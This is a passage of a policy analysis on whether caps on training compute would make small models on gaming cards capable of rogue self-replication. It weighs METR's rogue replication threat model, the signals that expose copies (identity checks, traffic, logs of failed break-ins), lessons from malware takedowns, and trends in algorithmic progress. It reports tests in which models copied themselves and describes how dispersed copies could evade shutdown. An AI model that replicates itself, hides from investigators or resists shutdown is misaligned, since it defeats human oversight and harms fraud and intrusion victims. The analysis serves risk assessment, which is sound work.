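A copy's behaviour leaves traces however small the building that houses it. A copy that rents hardware needs an account and a way to pay. A customer check links the account to a person or company, and the cloud company can shut the machine down as soon as it learns what is running on it. Every model that AISI tested in 2025 failed a simulated identity check, though AISI expected better image generators to make such checks much easier to pass.

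Renting small hardware helps copies stay hidden if the checks apply only to big customers. Cloud companies could examine everyone who rents a server with eight datacenter chips without bothering many people. Renting one gaming card is cheap and common, so checking every such customer would cost far more relative to the sums involved. Premise 5 is fairly strong in this case. If the rule had no minimum size, this advantage would largely disappear, and 500 small rentals would give the checks many more chances to catch the copies than six large ones.

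The small copies in the example would also need a steady income from customers or victims to cover their $180,000 a month. Customers can ask who they are dealing with, and fraud victims complain to their banks. A single small copy paying $365 a month is unlikely to attract the same attention, so the need for income does more to limit a population's growth than to reveal its first copy.

Network traffic is a similarly weak signal. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the most distinctive traffic of a training cluster stays on its internal network. A running model likewise reads its weights from local memory and sends out only text and commands. At 45 tokens per second, that is a few hundred bytes per second, far less than a voice call. Copying the weights transfers much more data, but at 16 GB they are smaller than many video games.

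The content and destination of the traffic are more revealing than its volume. A copy that spreads by breaking into computers has to contact its targets, and failed break-ins can leave records on machines it doesn't control. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there are about 999 failures for each new copy. Even against Palisade's easy targets, Qwen3.6-27B needed an average of three attempts for each working copy, while Claude Opus 4.6 needed about 1.2. A less capable model is therefore likely to leave more evidence for every copy it makes. This weakens premise 5, because models small enough to run on inconspicuous hardware are usually less capable.

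Records of break-in attempts help expose an AI copy only if somebody reads them. Automated attempts are so common on the internet that most owners ignore them, and a few more from an AI system might not stand out. Companies and governments are much more likely to investigate than home computer owners.

### METR's case that dispersed copies would survive

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is the best-known argument that authorities could not shut down a dispersed population of AI copies. In it, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes looked for an obstacle that would reliably stop runaway agents from multiplying and found none.

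According to the analysis, such agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for fraud that uses fake business emails to redirect payments. The analysis argues that identity requirements would not reliably keep the agents from getting hardware. It estimates that gaming cards made up about 10% of the world's computing capacity for inference at the time. Agents spread over many small sites could probably hide most of them, so shutting down the whole population would be impractical.

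The 10% figure is at least plausible. Three million gaming cards, each a third as powerful as an H100, would match the computing power of about a million H100s. That is 5% of the current stock of AI chips, if the average chip is about as powerful as an H100.

The conclusion depends on the agents being competent at every stage, including hiding from investigators. Nobody has shown that a model running on a gaming card can do this. METR's argument is about what sufficiently capable agents could achieve, so it would support premise 5 for compact models only if a demanding form of premise 3 also held.

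Experience with ordinary malware suggests that dispersed software is hard to eliminate. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, and later used their access to remove the program from infected machines. Emotet was back by November. Its operators could rebuild it, whereas a runaway copy would have to rebuild itself. But copies that carry their own weights don't need a central server, so police might have no single point from which to disable them all.

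### Limits on scale

Even if nobody could remove every copy, governments and companies could limit the number by denying copies access to most datacenter chips, which have known owners and require a large building or a cloud account to use. An agreement that tracked new chips from the factory would also make it harder for the copies to get better hardware as their machines aged.

If the agents earned METR's estimate of $200 million a year and spent it all on gaming cards at $0.25 per agent-hour, about 91,000 of them could run on 46,000 cards. That would be a large criminal organisation, but its computing power would equal only about 15,000 H100s, less than a tenth of one percent of the world's AI chips. Legitimate users would have over a thousand times as much computing power, and they could use some of it to look for the copies.

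Growth also makes the copies easier to notice, because more agents commit more frauds, open more accounts and contact more machines. If they gathered their hardware in one place, perhaps to train a better model, satellite images and power records could reveal them. Large training runs are hard to spread across homes because the connections between them are slow. A population that stayed small and scattered could therefore survive longer but would have little ability to improve its own weights. It might still replace them with someone else's stronger open model.

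### Whether scattered weak copies matter

Some people agree that the copies would be hard to remove but doubt that they would be a major danger. Companies already run far more capable models on far more hardware and give them access to code, money and other companies' systems. A misaligned model inside an AI developer could influence the training of its successors, which a 27-billion-parameter model on somebody's gaming computer can't do. On this view, effort would be better spent on controlling the large models that people deploy on purpose than on hunting small copies.

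Thousands of agents committing fraud or breaking into hospital computer systems would do serious harm without taking over or threatening any government, and the victims would have no company to ask to turn the agents off.

Scattered copies might matter most to governments that were trying to slow AI development. They could close data centres and stop new training runs, but copies already running in homes would continue. Removing all of them might be harder than agreeing on the slowdown. But governments able to enforce a worldwide cap would also have unusual power to restrict accounts, payments and hardware sales. How far they would use that power against a few thousand weak copies would depend on how much damage the copies were doing, because removing the last of them would require searching private homes, which is a serious intrusion.

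## What would run on consumer hardware without a cap

Premise 6 is that capable small models would come about because of a cap. No cap is in force, yet developers keep publishing small models that can do what only the largest models could do about a year earlier. For the premise to hold, a cap would have to make the best model that runs on a gaming card better than it would otherwise have been, or make it arrive sooner.

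### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one top gaming card took 6 to 12 months to match the scores of frontier models, the most capable models of any kind. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science test, in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

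The size limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the charts. The lag was six months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and seven months on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, another set of exam questions. It was twelve months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. Compression could lengthen it a little more, because published scores usually come from uncompressed models, and a model with 40 billion parameters fits in 32 GB of memory only at about six bits per weight or fewer.

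Epoch AI doesn't appear to have updated this figure in 2026, but its other data allow a rough estimate. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on that scale since September 2024. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which fits on a gaming graphics card when compressed to 4 bits per weight. Epoch AI gives the hosted version 144.9 points. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so the lag was about ten months, though the score's margin of error (141 to 151 points) means it could be anywhere from 3 to 14 months. The model scored about 12 points below the best model at the time.

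A high general score doesn't guarantee skill at replication. The same Qwen model never replicated itself in Air and colleagues' tests, while the dense Qwen3.6-27B sometimes did.

### The lag of open models of any size

Larger open models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months, or 7 ECI points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026.

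The two 2026 figures aren't quite consistent, because at 14 points a year the frontier would take about seven months to rise 8 points. New models raise the frontier in jumps, so the time since a closed model first reached a score can be short even when the best closed model is now far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. That matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60.

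The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, as of October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The cyber figure matters more for replication, which may require breaking into machines. The leading open model in cyber skills, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Recent GLM flagships are far too large for a gaming card, but small models may acquire the same skill later.

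Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in most of Air and colleagues' trials, came out in February 2026. If the ten-month lag holds, models of similar general ability should run on gaming cards around the end of 2026, even without a cap. Models with similar hacking skills might take a few months longer. This timing is close to Anthropic's prediction for small models that can replicate.

### How fast training requirements fall

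Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Under a cap, this would be the main way for new models to improve.

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Seven months after releasing it, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3.3 billion active parameters. Training that model on 36 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth as much, and it did better than the older model when it could reason at length. It also fits on a gaming graphics card, and its main training run would have been legal under the strictest cap.

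*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the general rate ranging from 3 to 60 times less compute each year.

The lowest estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that better methods had the same effect as doubling training compute every eight months, or multiplying it by 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, also based on research published in 2024.

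A middle estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Epoch combined its capability scores with data on training compute to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more compute.

The highest estimates are that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. They are based on models released between 2023 and 2025, and track the least compute used so far to reach each score. The factor of 16 is the median across score levels, and 60 is a weighted average. Neither is precise, because the factors for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison, but only as a check on its main method.

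The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after pretraining, which leaves out post-training improvements. The highest estimates measure how little training compute a later developer needs to match an earlier one. The later developer can distill the earlier model and already knows that the goal is possible. Newer models also reason for longer, which replaces training compute with inference compute, and some may owe part of their scores to benchmark tuning. The method uses the model with the least training compute at each performance level, so underestimating one model's compute can change the trend.

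The rate of catching up is the right measure for a gaming card, because it shows how soon a small model can do what a large one did before. But some of that speed depends on other developers continuing to train larger models. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B partly on the outputs of larger models in the same family, and the largest of them took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly five times the strictest cap. The highest rates are therefore weak evidence of how fast small models would improve if nobody trained better large models for them to learn from.

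### The "meek models" argument

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that models made on small budgets will eventually come close to the frontier without any limit on large ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, call these "meek" models. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at the same level but multiplies spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. The difference in loss after t years is

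> 1070 × (3.9^t × 10^20)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × 10^20)^−0.155

The small exponent means that each further multiplication of compute lowers the loss by less. With these values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after three years and four months. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and to 0.01 after twenty, even though the richer developer's lead in compute keeps growing.

In this argument, people who only run models gain even faster because they don't pay for training. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective model size a user can afford to run grows ninefold a year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap closes quickly.

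A gaming card imposes a different limit, however, because its memory stays the same when hosted models become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the scores of models at a fixed price per token converged on the frontier. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap to the frontier seemed to stay constant or grow, though they call those data inconclusive. They also assume that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and say they are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning or for competition between AI systems.

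A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether small models catch up depends on how ability is measured. If the measure has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, they eventually do. If it has no ceiling, they catch up only when the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

Suppose that a task consists of independent steps and one mistake ruins it. A small model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and a large one on 0.1%. Later, both become ten times more reliable:

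| | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, at first | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, later | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task with even odds, at first | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Longest task with even odds, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The small model has nearly caught up with the large one on short tasks but has fallen further behind on long ones. Both kinds of task matter for replication. Copying weights to a poorly protected machine is a short task, and a model only needs to be good enough to do it. Surviving for months means competing against defenders who use better models, so the large model can keep its advantage there. Fogelson and colleagues similarly distinguish dangerous abilities that matter once a model crosses a threshold from those that depend on how well defenders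 respond.

They also note that leading companies may keep better algorithms secret, which would slow smaller developers down. Even without this secrecy, convergence can take a long time, and the gap may grow before it shrinks.

In this argument, small models improve because hardware and algorithms improve for everyone. A cap on large models would narrow the gap between large and small models by holding the large ones back. It would make small models more capable than they would otherwise be only if it made algorithms improve faster.

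### Why the strictest proposal restricts research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the cap. Barnett, who works at the institute behind the proposal, writes that governments would have to lower the cap and monitor smaller clusters as algorithms improve. He adds that controlling AI by limiting compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

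A gaming card a third as fast as an H100 would perform about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, given the H100 speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The table gives estimates of how many years of algorithmic progress it would take before one such card could match each of two larger training runs in a year. The figure for GPT-5 relies on Epoch AI's speculative estimate that its training used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

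| Annual fall in the compute needed | To match a 10^24 FLOP run | To match GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.1 years | 7.9 years |
| 6 times | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

These are minimum times. Training takes several times as much memory per parameter as inference, so a card can run larger models than it can train. Nobody knows, either, whether progress can continue at these rates for so long. But a card can run a model trained on a larger cluster, so such models would reach home computers much earlier.

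The restrictions would cover research that makes AI more capable in general or helps people train one model across scattered computers. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly, which is easier because relatively few people can do frontier research. This would fail if researchers moved to countries that don't cooperate, and it would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread.

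### Four cases over three years

A cap's effect on the best model a gaming card can run depends on what else the law restricts. The estimates below compare four cases in ECI points, measured relative to the frontier on the day the cap takes effect. They illustrate how the assumptions work and are not forecasts.

In all four cases, the best model on a gaming card starts at −12 points, the gap estimated for February 2026. Without a cap, the frontier rises by 14 points a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year for the largest models. With Epoch AI's sixfold algorithmic progress, effective compute grows thirtyfold. If each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth the same number of points, that number is

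> 14 ÷ log10(30) ≈ 9.5 points

Better algorithms then contribute 7.4 points a year, and more compute contributes 6.6. The cap is 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs before it use 10^26 FLOP.

- **No cap.** Small models stay 12 points behind a frontier that keeps moving.
- **Cap with research and distillation left free.** Small models continue at their old pace until they catch up with the last large models trained before the cap. After that they gain only from better algorithms.
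- **Cap that also bars teachers above it.** New models have a hundredth of the old frontier's compute and no help from stronger teachers, so they start at −19 and gain only from better algorithms. Existing small models remain available.
- **Cap with research restrictions.** Algorithms improve at a fifth of the normal rate, and inspectors refuse large distillation runs.

| Case | After one year | After three years | Three-year result compared with the uncapped frontier |
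|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | +2 | +30 | its level 26 months after the start |
| Cap, research and distillation free | +1 | +16 | its level 14 months after the start |
| Cap, stronger teachers barred | −12 | +3 | its level 3 months after the start |
| Cap with research restrictions | −11 | −8 | its level 7 months before the start |

If the cap doesn't restrict research or distillation, it makes almost no difference in the first year, because small models can still be distilled from recent larger models. After three years, small models are 14 points behind where they would have been without a cap. Even so, a gaming card could run a much better model than any that existed when the cap began.

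A 20-fold difference in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the three-year figure by only 10 points, from +12 at 3× a year to +22 at 60×. The effect is small because a faster rate attributes more of the frontier's past rise to algorithms but doesn't change the rise itself, which is 14 points a year. The estimate of +16 also favors the small models, because it assumes that they keep the full benefit of distillation after matching their teachers. If that benefit faded, they would end between +3 and +16.

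The result for the case where stronger teachers are barred depends on people obeying a rule that inspectors would struggle to enforce. The initial 7-point penalty is the difference between the gaming-card model's actual score and the score expected from its compute alone, if its training run used about 10^24 FLOP. Stronger teachers may explain only part of that difference.

The small model is weakest under research restrictions, but the figure for their effect is a guess. If algorithms improved at half the normal rate instead of a fifth, the result would be about −1. If inspectors approved distillation from older models, small models could catch up with those models and then end near +3.

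A higher cap would have less effect. With training runs growing fivefold a year from 10^26 FLOP, developers would take about 17 months to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so for most of the three years the best small models would be much the same as without a cap.

Qwen3.6-27B can already copy itself to easy targets, and none of these laws would remove it from the computers that hold it. A cap could still slow further gains in ability.

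A cap could still help runaway copies relative to defenders. Without one, defenders would have models about 12 points better than any that could run on a gaming card. Under a cap, small models could catch up with the last large models trained before it, and new large models would improve more slowly. The defenders' lead in quality could therefore shrink, though they would still have far more hardware.

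### Whether more effort would make small models better

People who argue against caps often claim both that a cap would shift developers' effort toward small models and that the best small model would be better than it would have been without a cap. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because more effort doesn't guarantee a better model.

The case for the second claim is that a company that can no longer improve its products with larger training runs would pay its best researchers to get more from the same amount of compute. It would also have spare hardware. The compute for one run of 10^26 FLOP would be enough for a hundred runs at the strictest cap, and each could test a different method at the largest scale allowed. The results would help anyone training a model to run on a gaming card.

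To make up for the cap entirely once small models had caught up with the last uncapped ones, this effort would have to get 14 points a year from algorithms alone, instead of 7.4. In the four-case calculation, that means cutting the compute needed thirtyfold a year instead of sixfold. Companies also have strong reasons to save compute even without a cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

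A cap could also slow progress. Developers would have no new teacher models trained above the limit, and companies with less capable products might earn less and spend less on research. Algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and to the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Both changes save more compute the larger the training run is. If future improvements work the same way, a cap would remove part of their benefit. The paper's finding relies partly on extrapolation.

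Small models also benefit directly from large training budgets. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training text per active parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times the compute-optimal amount. Training a dense model with 27 billion parameters at that ratio would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the strictest cap. A sparse model with 3 billion active parameters, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, could train on over 50 trillion tokens within that cap. The cap might therefore shift effort toward small sparse models, the kind that did worse in Air and colleagues' tests.

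Nobody has tested either claim directly, because no cap has existed. American controls on exports of advanced chips to China offer a partial comparison. Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency and publish many of the best small models, which fits the first claim. But the best open models, most of them Chinese, still trail the frontier. Chinese developers could also learn from American models trained without such limits, so their success can't show how fast small models would improve if everyone had to stop training larger ones.
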